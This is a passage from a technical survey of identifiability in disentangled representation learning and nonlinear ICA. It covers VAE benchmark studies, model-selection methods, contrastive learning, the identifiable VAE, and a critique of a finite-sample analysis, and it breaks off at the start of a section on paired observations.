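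Therefore, no single fixed prior can make a model identifiable if its mixing function is unrestricted. Gresele and colleagues reach the same conclusion for independent samples from one distribution. Identifiability requires either restricting the mixing function or using information beyond the unlabelled observations.

### Why both the model and the data need a bias

In the abstract of their 2018 paper, Locatello and colleagues describe unsupervised disentanglement as "fundamentally impossible without inductive biases on both the models and the data". The theorem concerns arbitrary generative models. They accept that the process behind a particular real data set may have structure that a suitable inductive bias can exploit. In their commentary, they add that some models may naturally converge to a solution that disentangles z and not f(z).

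VAE training may create such a preference. For each observation, the training objective equals log p(x) minus the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution q(z | x) and the exact distribution of the latent variables given x. The direct and scrambled models have the same log p(x) when both fit the data perfectly, but their divergences can differ, because the encoder outputs only Gaussians and a nonlinear f may distort the exact distribution into a shape that a Gaussian fits badly. Training can then favour one of two models that fit the data equally well. The theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns what the data distribution determines, not which solution an optimiser reaches.

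Another possible bias comes from the way f is built. In the rotated-Gaussian construction, the false mixing function contains the cumulative distribution functions of the factors. For the squares, the scrambled program works only because its drawing rule fits the uniform distributions exactly. Gresele and colleagues call such solutions "non-generic", since one would not expect the mechanism that turns causes into effects to be tuned to the distribution of the causes. A learner could reject models with this kind of coincidence, but an existing criterion they examined does not reliably detect it. The criterion requires the density of the factors to be uncorrelated with the amount by which the mixing function stretches space, and every model with uniform factors passes. Darmois's construction can rewrite any data as a mixture of uniform factors, so false models pass too.

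A bias in the model selects one solution among those that fit, but whether that solution is the true one depends on how the data were generated. Suppose some pictures show a white strip of fixed height, whose position and half-width are independent Gaussians with the same spread. As with the Gaussian squares, the left and right edges explain the pictures equally well. If the strip is a sign that moves sideways and comes in different widths, a method biased towards position and width finds the true factors. If the strip is the gap between two sliding doors that move independently, a method biased towards edges finds them instead. Neither mechanism is contrived, so a rule against coincidences would not determine which method to use.

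Since the pictures are the same, the method learns the same thing from them. Only an assumption about where the pictures came from can justify choosing one bias over the other. Locatello and colleagues therefore asked researchers to state the inductive biases of their methods, and in the same paper they tested how well the biases of existing methods work.

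## The study of 12,000 models: objectives, hyperparameters and random seeds (2018–2020)

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 VAEs on images with known factors and scored how well each model separated those factors, to see how often the inductive biases of existing methods suit the data. The models differed in their training objective, the strength of the objective's penalty and their random seed, which determines random choices such as the initial weights.

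### The design

The study crossed six variants of the VAE objective with six penalty strengths, 50 random seeds and seven data sets, for a total of 12,600 combinations.

| Objective | Change to the ordinary VAE | Strengths tried |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | Multiplies the KL term by β | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 16 |
| AnnealedVAE | Holds the KL term near a target that rises during training | Final target of 5, 10, 25, 50, 75, 100 |
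| FactorVAE | Penalises total correlation, which a second network estimates | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 100 |
| β-TCVAE | Penalises total correlation, which a formula estimates from each batch of images | 1, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| DIP-VAE-I | Pushes the covariance matrix of the encoder's means towards the identity | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 |
| DIP-VAE-II | Pushes the covariance matrix of samples from the encoder towards the identity | 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 |

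The AnnealedVAE gradually raises its target for how much information the latent variables carry. This is meant to make the encoder learn one factor at a time, starting with the one that most improves the reconstruction.

In four of the data sets, the factors fully determine each image. dSprites shows white shapes on a black background, Cars3D shows cars, and SmallNORB shows toys. Shapes3D shows an object in a room and has six factors: the colours of the floor, wall and object, the object's size and shape, and the camera angle. The other three data sets are versions of dSprites with random colours, a noisy background, or a background cut from Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*.

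Every model had the same convolutional network and ten latent variables, and trained for 300,000 steps with the same optimiser settings. The data suited the methods because the true factors were independent, as the methods assume. The batch size of 64 images may have hurt some methods, since the original work on the β-TCVAE had used 2,048 and the original work on the DIP-VAEs had used 400. Locatello and colleagues argue that a fair comparison requires uniform settings.

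They scored each model in six ways:

- The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores test whether a classifier can tell, from the latent variables, which factor stayed fixed in a batch of images while the others varied.
- The mutual information gap (MIG) takes the two coordinates that carry the most information about a factor, and divides the difference between them by the factor's entropy. The SAP score makes a similar comparison with prediction errors.
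- DCI Disentanglement and Modularity measure whether each coordinate relates to only one factor.

These scores can be much stricter than the MCC. When the position and size of the squares are independent Gaussians with equal spread, the two edges are equally informative about position and equally informative about size. An encoder that returns the edges therefore has a MIG of 0, although its MCC is about 0.71.

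### How much the seed matters

The scores of the six objectives overlapped heavily, and no objective was consistently the best. Scores also varied widely among the 50 runs with the same objective and regularization strength, so a good run with a poorly chosen strength often beat a bad run with a well-chosen strength.

Locatello and colleagues used least squares to predict each model's disentanglement score from its objective and regularization strength. Averaged over data sets and metrics, the objective alone explained 37% of the variance in scores, and the objective and strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% was due to variation between random seeds.

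Bachem (2019), a co-author of the study, wrote in the Google blog post *Evaluating the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the seed affects the scores more than the choice of model and the strength of regularisation do. In his example, FactorVAE scores on Cars3D, the objective explains 26% of the variance, the strength of regularisation another 16%, and the seed the remaining 58%.

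The seed's average of 41% over the whole study is only slightly more than the objective's 37%, and less than the 59% for the objective and strength together. The averages do support the paper's weaker claim that seeds and hyperparameters seem to matter more than the choice of model, with 63% against 37%.

The balance also varies between data sets. The table shows the published shares, averaged over the six scores. Three rows add up to 101% because of rounding.

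| Data set | Objective | Added by strength | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy-dSprites | 19% | 13% | 68% |
| Cars3D | 25% | 16% | 60% |
| Shapes3D | 20% | 36% | 44% |
| dSprites | 34% | 26% | 41% |
| Color-dSprites | 33% | 31% | 36% |
| Scream-dSprites | 63% | 14% | 24% |
| SmallNORB | 65% | 18% | 17% |

The seed matters more than the objective on five of the seven data sets, but much less on SmallNORB and Scream-dSprites. For the BetaVAE score, the objective's share ranges from 1% on Cars3D to 89% on Scream-dSprites. A large share does not necessarily help with choosing an objective, because one failing objective can produce it. The AnnealedVAE did poorly on Scream-dSprites, which may explain part of the 89%.

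The shares also depend on what the study varied. Locatello and colleagues chose the six strengths in advance and tested only one network design, one optimiser and one number of latent variables. A wider range of any of these could have reduced the seed's share. Other limits they list are that the images were mostly synthetic and that each data set had only a few factors, all discrete.

### Choosing a good run without labels

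Runs with the same settings differ so much that a practitioner has to find a good one among many. The six scores cannot be used for this because they require labels, which an unsupervised method is supposed to do without. Locatello and colleagues add that showing that some setting and seed score well is not enough, since a practitioner would still not know how to find them.

The study found no rule of thumb for choosing the regularization strength that worked across data sets and disentanglement scores. It also tested quantities computable without labels: the reconstruction error, the KL term, the full VAE objective and the total correlation of the latent variables. These correlated with some of the scores on some data sets, but without a clear pattern. The impossibility theorem gives a reason to expect this, since an entangled model can fit the data as well as a disentangled one.

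The last approach chose settings on one labeled data set and reused them on another. Each trial started with a random seed, score and data set, which were used to find the objective and strength with the highest score. A model with these settings was then compared to a randomly chosen model, using a different seed. The table gives the share of 10,000 trials in which the chosen settings did at least as well as the random model.

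| | Tested on the same data set | Tested on a different data set |
|---|---|---|
| Tested with the same score | 80.7% | 59.3% |
| Tested with a different score | 62.6% | 54.9% |

Settings that carried no information would win about half the time. When only the seed changes, the chosen settings win about four times in five, so good settings carry over between seeds, but choosing them requires labels for that data set. If the data set stays the same and the score changes, for example from the MIG to the FactorVAE score, they win 62.6% of the time, because settings that are good by one score may not be good by another. Tuning a method on labelled images and then applying it to new, unlabelled ones corresponds to changing only the data set and seed, in which case the chosen settings win 59.3% of the time. If the score changes too, they do barely better than chance.

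Settings transferred well only between dSprites and Color-dSprites, which contain the same shapes. Even then, transferring settings can't separate good seeds from bad ones on the new data.

### Sampled and mean representations

Most of the objectives are designed to make the dimensions of the encoder's samples independent, but researchers usually use the encoder's mean as the representation. Locatello and colleagues computed both for 10,000 images per model, fitted a Gaussian distribution to each set, and calculated its total correlation. Stronger penalties generally lowered the total correlation of the samples but raised that of the means, most clearly for β-VAE and β-TCVAE. The main exception was DIP-VAE-I, which directly penalises correlations between the dimensions of the mean.

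The encoder's noise can make its samples much less correlated than its means. Suppose the means of two latent variables each have variance 0.1 across the data set and a correlation of 0.8, and the encoder adds independent noise with variance 0.9 to each. The covariance of the samples is still 0.08, but their variances are now 1, so their correlation is only 0.08. The total correlation of two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which is 0.51 for the means and 0.003 for the samples. An encoder can therefore keep the total correlation penalty low by adding noise, without separating the factors.

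The gap matters because coordinates that each depend on a different independent factor must be independent. If the means are correlated, at least one coordinate depends on several factors, or several coordinates depend on the same factor.

### Usefulness for later tasks

One argument for disentangled representations was that later tasks would need fewer labelled examples. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict the true factors from each representation, using between 10 and 10,000 examples. They defined a representation's statistical efficiency as the classifiers' accuracy with 100 examples divided by their accuracy with 10,000. Representations with higher disentanglement scores were not reliably more efficient.

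Higher scores were correlated with higher accuracy on the versions of dSprites and, to some degree, on Shapes3D, but the relationship was weaker or absent on other data sets. Locatello and colleagues could not tell whether disentanglement caused the higher accuracy. Some of the scores may partly measure how much information a representation contains, and more information would help a classifier whether or not the factors are separate.

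Locatello et al. also advise caution about the negative result. Their models did not reliably disentangle the factors, so models trained with labels might give different results. The study also did not test other possible benefits of disentanglement, such as interpretability and fairness. In addition, the efficiency measure can be high for a nearly useless model. A model that is 30% accurate with 100 examples and 31% accurate with 10,000 has an efficiency of 0.97. Some AnnealedVAE models on Scream-dSprites had high efficiency for this reason.

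### What the journal version changed

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations and their Evaluation* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), the longer version of the study, covered over 14,000 models. It added an eighth data set, MPI3D, which consists of real images of a robotic arm, and a seventh score, the interventional robustness score (IRS), which measures how stable the representation of one factor is when other factors change. The transfer results changed little, at 81.9%, 62.1%, 59.6% and 52.7% for the same four conditions.

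The new score affects the variance analysis. The text still gives 37% for the objective and 59% for the objective and strength together, but the shares in the appendix average about 43% and 64%, which leaves 36% for the seed, less than the objective's share. Most of the difference comes from the IRS, for which the objective and strength together explain about 90% of the variance. Without it, the averages are 38% and 60%. Whether the seed or the objective matters more on average therefore depends on the choice of scores.

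In the journal version, Locatello and colleagues also found that different scores can rank the same models in opposite orders. On Shapes3D, a FactorVAE had a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI Disentanglement of 0.77, while a DIP-VAE-I had a MIG of 0.33 and a DCI Disentanglement of 0.94. The two models looked about equally disentangled when the researchers varied one latent variable at a time and inspected the images.

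Part of the explanation is that the scores penalise different faults. MIG and SAP penalise a factor that is spread over several coordinates, while DCI Disentanglement penalises a coordinate that captures several factors. Suppose position p and size r are whole numbers from 0 to 9, and an encoder returns 10p + r in one coordinate and random noise in the others. That coordinate determines both factors and the others carry no information, so MIG, computed exactly, is 1. DCI Disentanglement is 0, because the one useful coordinate is equally important for both factors.

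When Locatello and colleagues recomputed the scores with 10,000 labelled examples, the rankings were similar, so measurement noise probably explains little of the variation between random seeds. They also softened their conclusion about whether disentanglement is useful. By then, other studies had found that some kinds of disentanglement helped with fairness and let models learn abstract visual reasoning from fewer examples.

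### Choosing runs that agree with other runs

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) proposed Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), a way to choose runs without labels, in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*. The method assumes that disentangled representations of the same data resemble each other, while entangled ones differ from run to run. They base the first half on earlier theoretical work, which found that VAE training tends to align the latent variables with particular directions in the data. They base the second half mostly on experiments in which networks trained on the same task learned different representations.

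UDR compares each run with several others that have the same settings but different seeds. For each pair, it fills a table R with the similarity between every latent variable of one run and every latent variable of the other. Absolute values make the sign irrelevant. The method also ignores latent variables that carry almost no information, meaning that their KL divergence from the prior is at most 0.01. If the runs have dₐ and d_b informative latent variables, the score of the pair is

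(1 / (dₐ + d_b)) × [Σ (largest entry)² / (sum of entries), over all rows and columns of R].

A run's score is the median over its comparisons. *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (2020) gives 5 to 50 as the usual number of models in a set.

In the earlier example of squares with Gaussian position and size, ordinary correlations can serve as the similarities. If one run returns (p, r) and another returns (−r, p), every row and column of R contains one 1 and one 0, so the score is 1. If the other run returns the edges instead, every entry is 0.71, so each row and column contributes 0.5/1.41 and the score is 0.35.

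But two runs that both return the edges also score 1, because UDR measures only statistical identifiability. Duan and colleagues might not count this as a fault, because they argue that many data sets have several equally valid sets of factors. Colour, for example, can be described by hue and saturation or by amounts of red, green and blue, and a model gets a lower supervised score if it learns a different set from the one in the labels. A user who needs a particular set still has to check which one the runs have found.

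Duan and colleagues tested UDR on 5,400 models, covering six objectives with six settings each, trained with 50 seeds on each of three data sets. They report that UDR was about as good as the supervised scores for choosing models, and that its ranking correlated well with performance on a fairness task and a reinforcement learning task. They warn that UDR's assumption may fail for models other than these VAEs. Locatello and colleagues wrote in 2020 that UDR could help select stable settings, but still called unsupervised model selection unsolved.

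### Choosing runs with a few labels

Another response was to allow a small number of labels. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) point out that researchers who pick the best runs by looking at the images are already using supervision, and argue that they should make that supervision explicit. The impossibility theorem does not apply when some labels are available, because the labels show the true factors. In the squares example, a few images with known positions and sizes are enough to distinguish a run that returns position and size from one that returns the edges.

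*Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* tested whether labels for 100 or 1,000 images are enough to select good models. A hundred labels cover 0.01% of dSprites and 0.5% of Cars3D. The study trained 23,040 models without labels, computed the MIG, DCI Disentanglement and SAP score on the labelled images, and checked whether these scores identified the models that did well on a separate test set of 10,000 images. The BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores were unsuitable for selection because they require control over the factors that generate the images.

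With 100 labels, MIG and DCI Disentanglement generally ranked the models much as the test scores other than Modularity did. The SAP score did worse because computing it requires training a classifier for each factor, and some factors have many values. Car type in Cars3D, for example, has 183 values, more than the number of labelled images. With 1,000 labels, the SAP score improved considerably.

Selection still worked when Locatello and colleagues made the labels imprecise, either by grouping each factor into at most five values or by replacing labels with random ones 10% of the time. It worked less well, but was still useful, when they labelled only two of the factors. They therefore recommend labelling many factors roughly rather than a few precisely.

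Using labels to select a model works only if training has produced a good one, so it still relies on the biases of the VAEs. Locatello and colleagues also used the labels during training, by adding a term to the objective that ties the latent variables to the known factors. With as few as 100 labelled images, this gave better disentanglement and better results on later tasks than using the labels to choose among models trained without them.

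## Identifiability from an observed auxiliary variable (since 2016)

Labels for a hundred pictures can identify the true factors, but so can much weaker information. ICA researchers showed this two years before the impossibility theorem. Their approach requires an auxiliary variable u, such as a time segment or a class label, that is observed alongside the data and changes the distribution of the factors. It need not reveal the value of any factor.

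Suppose the squares appear in a video. In the first part, position p and half-width r are independent Gaussians, each with variance 1. In the second part, only the variance of the position changes, rising to 4. The covariance of the two edges, p − r and p + r, equals the variance of p minus the variance of r, so it is 0 in the first part and 3 in the second. The edges are independent in the first part and dependent in the second, while position and half-width are independent in both. Someone who sees only the first part cannot tell whether the factors are position and half-width or the two edges. Someone who sees both parts can rule out the edges by assuming that the factors are independent within each part and that the same program drew all the pictures.

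### Time-contrastive learning

*Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) presents time-contrastive learning, a training method based on changes of this kind.

1. Cut a time series into T segments, for example of equal length.
2. Label each observation with the number of its segment.
3. Train a neural network to predict the label from a single observation. The last hidden layer computes n features h(x), and a linear classifier turns them into a probability for each segment.
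4. Discard the classifier and keep the features.

Predicting an observation's segment is useful for training because the observation carries information about its segment only through differences between the segments' distributions.

The proof assumes that the sources are independent, that x = f(s) for a smooth invertible f, and that the log density of source i in segment τ is λᵢ(τ)q(sᵢ) plus a constant. For Gaussian sources whose variance changes, q(s) = −s²/2 and λᵢ(τ) is one divided by the variance. Write g for the inverse of f and Jg for its Jacobian. The log density of an observation in segment τ is then

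log p_τ(x) = Σᵢ λᵢ(τ) q(sᵢ) + log |det Jg(x)| − log Z(τ),

where Z(τ) is a normalising constant. The determinant measures how much g stretches space at x, and it depends on the unknown mixing function.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the classifier reaches the best possible predictions. Its output for segment τ relative to segment 1 then equals log p_τ(x) − log p₁(x), plus a constant if the segments differ in length. The determinant is the same in every segment, so the subtraction removes it and leaves

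Σᵢ [λᵢ(τ) − λᵢ(1)] q(sᵢ) = w_τ · h(x) + β_τ,

where w_τ holds the classifier's weights for segment τ and β_τ is a constant. There is one such equation per segment. Together they read L q(s) = W h(x) + β, where the rows of L hold the differences in λ. If L has rank n, one can solve for q(s), which is therefore a linear map of the features plus a constant.

Suppose the video has a third part, in which the position's variance is 1 again and the half-width's variance is 4. Let p and r now stand for deviations from the averages. The best classifier's output is (3/8)p² − ln 2 for part 2 relative to part 1, and (3/8)r² − ln 2 for part 3 relative to part 1. A linear formula must therefore be able to compute both p² and r² from the features. The squares of the edges, (p − r)² and (p + r)², don't allow this, because no weighted sum of them equals p².

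L can have rank n only if there are at least n + 1 segments. With fewer, recovery can fail. Suppose the video has only two segments, and the variances of position p and half-width r are (1, 1) in the first and (4, 9) in the second. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities, H, is constant along ellipses in the plane of p and r. Let every point move along its ellipse with velocity (∂H/∂r, −∂H/∂p)/p₁, where p₁ is the density in the first segment. This movement preserves both distributions but mixes p and r, so it gives a false pair of factors that fits both segments. A third segment with suitable variances adds a second family of ellipses. A point that has to stay on one curve from each family cannot move, and only the signs of p and r remain undetermined.

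The features are still a linear mixture of the functions q(sᵢ). Hyvärinen and Morioka propose separating them with linear ICA, since the q(sᵢ) are independent and cannot be Gaussian. Khemakhem and colleagues object that this step requires the number of segments to grow without limit and the segment distributions to be random in a certain sense, which is unrealistic when there are few segments. The sources are independent within each segment, but if two of them tend to have high variance in the same segments, their squares correlate over the whole series.

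When q is a square or an absolute value, it also discards the sign of each source. Hyvärinen and Morioka prove that the signs can be recovered, because the surface where sᵢ = 0 divides the observations into two halves, one of which can be called positive. They concede that this may be very difficult in practice.

In simulations with 20 sources and segments of 512 observations, time-contrastive learning recovered the q(sᵢ) reasonably well from nonlinear mixtures, while a linear ICA method, an earlier nonlinear one and an autoencoder failed. Recovery improved with more segments and got harder with more layers in the mixing network. Hyvärinen and Morioka also trained on recordings of magnetic brain activity from nine resting volunteers. In separate sessions, the learned features predicted the kind of stimulus better than features from the other methods. This is evidence that the features are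 useful, but not that they match the true sources of brain activity, which are unknown.

### Permutation-contrastive learning and the general form

Time-contrastive learning requires sources whose distributions change over time. In 2017 Hyvärinen and Morioka introduced permutation-contrastive learning for sources that keep the same distribution over time but depend on their own past. It trains a network to distinguish real pairs of successive observations, (x(t), x(t − 1)), from pairs (x(t), x(t*)) in which t* is a random time. The two kinds of pair differ only in their dependence over time. The method can recover sources with distributions identical to one another if their dependence over time is sufficiently non-Gaussian. Gaussian sources must have different autocorrelations, as Sprekeler and others had also required in 2014.

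Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, treated time-contrastive learning and permutation-contrastive learning as cases of one model. They assume that the sources s are independent given an observed auxiliary variable u, so that log p(s | u) = Σᵢ qᵢ(sᵢ, u). The sources need not be independent when all values of u are pooled. In time-contrastive learning, u is the time segment, and in permutation-contrastive learning, it is the previous observation. It can also be a class label, a position in an image, the sound that accompanies a picture, or the stimulus in a brain experiment.

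Generalised contrastive learning trains a network to distinguish real pairs (x, u) from pairs with shuffled values of u. The best possible output is log p(x | u) − log p(x), which equals Σᵢ qᵢ(sᵢ, u) − log p(s) because the Jacobian term cancels here too. The network's output has the form Σᵢ ψᵢ(hᵢ(x), u), so each feature interacts with u separately. If u affects the sources in enough different ways, this form can match the best output only when each feature depends on a single source. The method then recovers the sources up to their order and an invertible function of each, without a remaining linear mixture.

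"Enough different ways" is a condition on the first and second derivatives of all the qᵢ, which at each point form a list of 2n numbers for each value of u. At every point, there must be 2n + 1 values of u for which the differences between the first list and the other 2n are linearly independent. When u changes only one function of each source, as in the theorem for time-contrastive learning, the condition cannot hold, and Hyvärinen and colleagues again recover functions of the sources only up to a linear map. The proof also requires the features to be an invertible function of x. Their simulations did not enforce this, but the method still performed about as well as time-contrastive learning.

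### The identifiable VAE

These methods train a classifier, so they yield no model that can generate data. They also assume that there is no noise and that there are as many sources as observed variables. Khemakhem and colleagues removed these limits by making the prior of a VAE depend on u. In their identifiable VAE, or iVAE, the observation is x = f(z) + ε, where ε is noise independent of z, and the n latent variables may be fewer than the observed ones. The prior is

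p(z | u) = ∏ᵢ [Qᵢ(zᵢ) / Zᵢ(u)] exp(Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u)),

where j runs from 1 to k. The functions Tᵢⱼ are the sufficient statistics of latent variable i. The coefficients λᵢⱼ(u) determine how u changes its distribution, Qᵢ is a fixed function, and Zᵢ(u) normalises the density. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ² that both depend on u, k = 2, the statistics are z and z², and the coefficients are μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²).

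The model is trained much like an ordinary VAE, except that a third network computes the coefficients of the prior from u, the encoder receives u as well as x, and the KL term compares the encoder's output with p(z | u) instead of p(z).

Their first theorem has four conditions:

1. The characteristic function of the noise, which is the Fourier transform of its density, is zero at most on a set of measure zero. Gaussian noise satisfies this.
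2. The mixing function f is injective, meaning that different latent values never give the same noiseless observation.
3. The sufficient statistics are differentiable almost everywhere, and the k statistics of each latent variable are linearly independent on every set of positive measure.
4. There are nk + 1 values of u, written u₀ to u_nk, for which the nk vectors λ(u₁) − λ(u₀), …, λ(u_nk) − λ(u₀) are linearly independent.

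Suppose two models satisfy this setup and give the same distribution of x for every value of u. The theorem then states that

T(f⁻¹(x)) = A T̃(f̃⁻¹(x)) + c,

where the tilde marks the second model, A is an invertible matrix of size nk by nk, and c is a constant vector. The true latent variables and the learned ones agree after one applies the sufficient statistics and a linear map.

The proof first removes the noise. Adding independent noise multiplies the Fourier transform of a density by the characteristic function of the noise. Condition 1 allows division by that function, so the two models also agree without noise. The proof then takes logarithms and subtracts the equation for u₀ from those for the other values of u, which cancels the Jacobian terms, as in time-contrastive learning. Condition 4 allows the remaining linear equations to be solved for T, and condition 3 ensures that A is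 invertible.

### From a linear map to a permutation

Two further theorems reduce A to a reordering of the latent variables. If k is at least 2, it is enough that the sufficient statistics are twice differentiable and that f has all its second-order cross derivatives. If k = 1, the single statistic of each latent variable must not be monotonic (always increasing or always decreasing), and f must have continuous partial derivatives.

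An example with two Gaussian latent variables shows why monotonicity matters. Their variances change, so the statistic is z², which is not monotonic. The first theorem allows z₁² = a z̃₁² + b z̃₂² + c, where z̃₁ and z̃₂ are the learned latent variables. The left side is smallest along the whole curve z₁ = 0 in the (z̃₁, z̃₂) plane. If a and b were both positive, the right side would be smallest at a single point, and if either were negative, it would have no smallest value. So a or b must be zero, and z₁ depends on a single learned latent variable.

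If only the means of the Gaussians change, the statistic is z itself, which is monotonic, and the argument fails. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that a rotation then remains undetermined. Suppose position p and half-width r always have variance 1, while their means change from one part of the video to the next. The rotated coordinates (p − r)/√2 and (p + r)/√2 are also independent Gaussians with variance 1 in every part, and only their means change, however many parts the video has.

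The number of values of u that condition 4 requires depends on what u changes. For Gaussian latent variables, the counts are as follows.

| What u changes | Values of u for n latent variables | For n = 5 | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means only | n + 1 | 6 | A linear map, including any rotation |
| Variances only | n + 1 | 6 | Order, and an invertible function of each latent variable |
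| Means and variances | 2n + 1 | 11 | Order, and an invertible function of each latent variable |

Five latent variables with changing means and variances thus need 5 × 2 + 1 = 11 values of u, chosen so that the vectors in condition 4 are linearly independent. This is impossible, however many values there are, if two of the variables always have the same mean and variance as each other. Khemakhem and colleagues show that the condition almost surely holds when the coefficients vary randomly and independently. A single continuous u can also be enough, for example if one latent variable has variance u and another has variance u².

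### What the experiments showed

Khemakhem and colleagues tested the iVAE on simulated data with 40 segments of 1,000 samples each. A four-layer network mixed five Gaussian latent variables, whose variances changed between segments, into five observed variables. Six segments would have satisfied condition 4. The iVAE reached an MCC above 95%, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE failed to recover the latent variables. These failures agree with the impossibility results, since none of the three models received the segment label. The comparison therefore measures the value of the auxiliary variable more than the quality of the iVAE.

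Time-contrastive learning is a fairer comparison for the iVAE because it also uses the segment label. The iVAE did only slightly better on data of this kind with 10 to 50 segments, but Khemakhem and colleagues constructed a case in which time-contrastive learning fails. They used two latent variables and made the mean of the second vary strongly between segments. The second observed variable equalled this latent variable, while the first was a nonlinear mixture of both. The network could identify the segments from the second observed variable alone, so it classified them accurately without separating the mixture. With infinite data, the best classifier would still have to learn the exact densities, but with finite data a network can classify accurately without learning them when the task is this easy. The iVAE, which fits the whole distribution of x, recovered the latent variables.

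The iVAE's objective also helped to choose between runs. On a synthetic data set, runs with a higher objective had a higher MCC across different network sizes and learning rates. Locatello and colleagues had found no such dependable relationship for ordinary VAEs. However, an iVAE that satisfies the conditions can fit the data perfectly only with the right latent variables.

The published paper also claimed identifiability for discrete observations, such as binary data. Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in that proof and withdrew the claim in a corrigendum. Continuous latent variables have more possible values than discrete observations do, so a function from one to the other cannot be injective, as condition 2 requires. The pictures of white squares also fall outside the theorem, because shifting a square by a small fraction of a pixel can leave every pixel unchanged. In simulations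 with 100 discrete observed variables and ten latent variables, the iVAE still recovered the latent variables much better than an ordinary VAE. Khemakhem and colleagues think this strongly suggests that a different proof is possible.

### Testing the assumptions

The latent variables must be independent given u. Hyvärinen and colleagues warn that this rules out many convenient choices, including a u computed from x. For example, if u is the left edge of each square, then among squares whose left edge is at −20, a square at position −2 must have half-width 18, so position determines half-width. Real labels can violate this condition less obviously. If u is the type of object in a photograph, position and size may still be correlated among photographs of cups. Nobody can check conditional independence directly without observing the factors, although a model that fits badly for some values of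 u gives a reason to doubt it.

The mixing function must also be the same for all values of u. This was a problem in the brain recordings, where subjects and sessions differed for reasons unrelated to brain activity. A network trained to distinguish all segments from all sessions mainly learned these differences, so Hyvärinen and Morioka gave each session its own classifier and shared only the features.

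Whether u varies enough is also hard to verify, because condition 4 concerns the coefficients of the true latent variables. Narrowly satisfying this condition may not be enough in practice. Suppose two segments determine q₁ + q₂ and q₁ + 1.01q₂. These equations have a unique solution, but an error of 0.01 in one of them shifts q₂ by 1. When no useful u is available, some later models infer one. Work on causal representation learning treats the values of u as environments in which interventions have changed the latent variables.

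Even when all the conditions hold, the theorems don't guarantee that training on a real data set ends near the true solution, because they concern the exact distribution of the data. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the iVAE finds the true parameters, up to the stated indeterminacy, if the data are infinite, training fully maximises the objective, and the encoder's family of distributions contains the exact distribution of z given x and u. The last requirement is hard to meet because the iVAE's encoder, like that of an ordinary VAE, outputs only Gaussians. The theorems for the contrastive methods also assume unlimited data and a perfectly trained network.

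### How many observations are needed

Lyu and Fu (2022), in *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, studied generalised contrastive learning with a limited number of observations. Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, credits them with the first such analysis and reports that their bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations. Jiang claims a faster rate, 1/N, and an exact answer to how many observations are needed. Reaching an MCC of at least 1 − ε with d sources would require a number proportional to d/(ε²Δ), apart from a term for the desired confidence, where Δ is the smallest KL divergence between the source distributions for two values of u.

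The proofs do not support this claim. The argument for the upper bound contains a term proportional to √(d/N), which Jiang drops in the last step. With d = 10 and N = 10,000, that term is 0.032 before constants, while the claimed d/N is 0.001. Keeping the term gives the slower rate that the analysis was meant to improve, and the required number of observations then grows with 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε². A positive Δ also does not ensure identifiability, because Δ is positive for Gaussians when only their means change, and the factors may then be identified only up to a rotation.

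The lower bound has a different fault. Jiang constructs many problems that differ in the signs of the sources' means and argues that a method must find these signs to recover the sources. But the problems all share one mixing function, so a fixed encoder that inverts it recovers the sources in every problem without any data. The MCC also ignores signs.

The experiments raise further doubts. The error should fall in proportion to N^(−0.5), so increasing N from 500 to 10,000 observations should reduce it by 78%. In the best of 15 training configurations, the fitted exponent was −0.0014, which gives a reduction of 0.4%. Jiang attributes the gap to imperfect optimisation. However, the experiment used only five values of u for ten sources, and condition 4 requires at least 11 even when u changes only one statistic per source.

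Jiang also reports that the number of observations needed for an error of 0.10 grows exactly in proportion to d, at 500 per source. Ten sources would then need 5,000 observations, but another experiment in the same preprint, with the same d, N and Δ, gives errors between 0.53 and 0.65. The preprint has a placeholder instead of a link to its code, so readers cannot easily check which result is right. The preprint's rule of thumb of 500d/Δ observations is therefore not a safe basis for planning a study.

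## Identifiability from paired observations (since 2020)

When no auxiliary variable is available, pairs of observations that share some of their factors can make the factors identifiable. Such pairs are common. For example, neighbouring video frames often show the same objects in the same light, with only one object moved.

In the example of squares with uniform factors, the direct program draws each square from a position p and a half-width r, and the scrambled program draws the same pictures from two other numbers, p̂ and r̂. Suppose each program draws pairs by keeping one of its factors and redrawing the other. The direct program can pair picture A (p = 4, r = 12) with picture B (p = 0, r = 12). The scrambled program practically never draws this pair, because p̂ and r̂ both differ between A and B. It can pair A with a picture C that has the same r̂, but the direct program practically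 never does. The two programs therefore have the same distribution of single pictures, p(x), but different joint distributions of pairs, p(x₁, x₂).

The theorems on auxiliary variables do not cover paired pictures, even though the first picture of a pair resembles an auxiliary variable for the second. They require the factors to be independent given the auxiliary variable. If exactly one factor changes in each pair, this condition fails, because a change in position implies that the half-width stayed the same.

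### A model with an unknown shared subset

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) studies pairs of observations with no record of which factors changed between them. Locatello's doctoral thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), presents this setting as a response to the finding that a few labels are enough to find good models, since pairs remove the need to observe the factors at all. The model generates each pair from d independent factors.

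1. Draw z = (z₁, …, z_d) and produce the first observation, x₁ = f(z).
2. Draw a random set S of d − k factors to keep.
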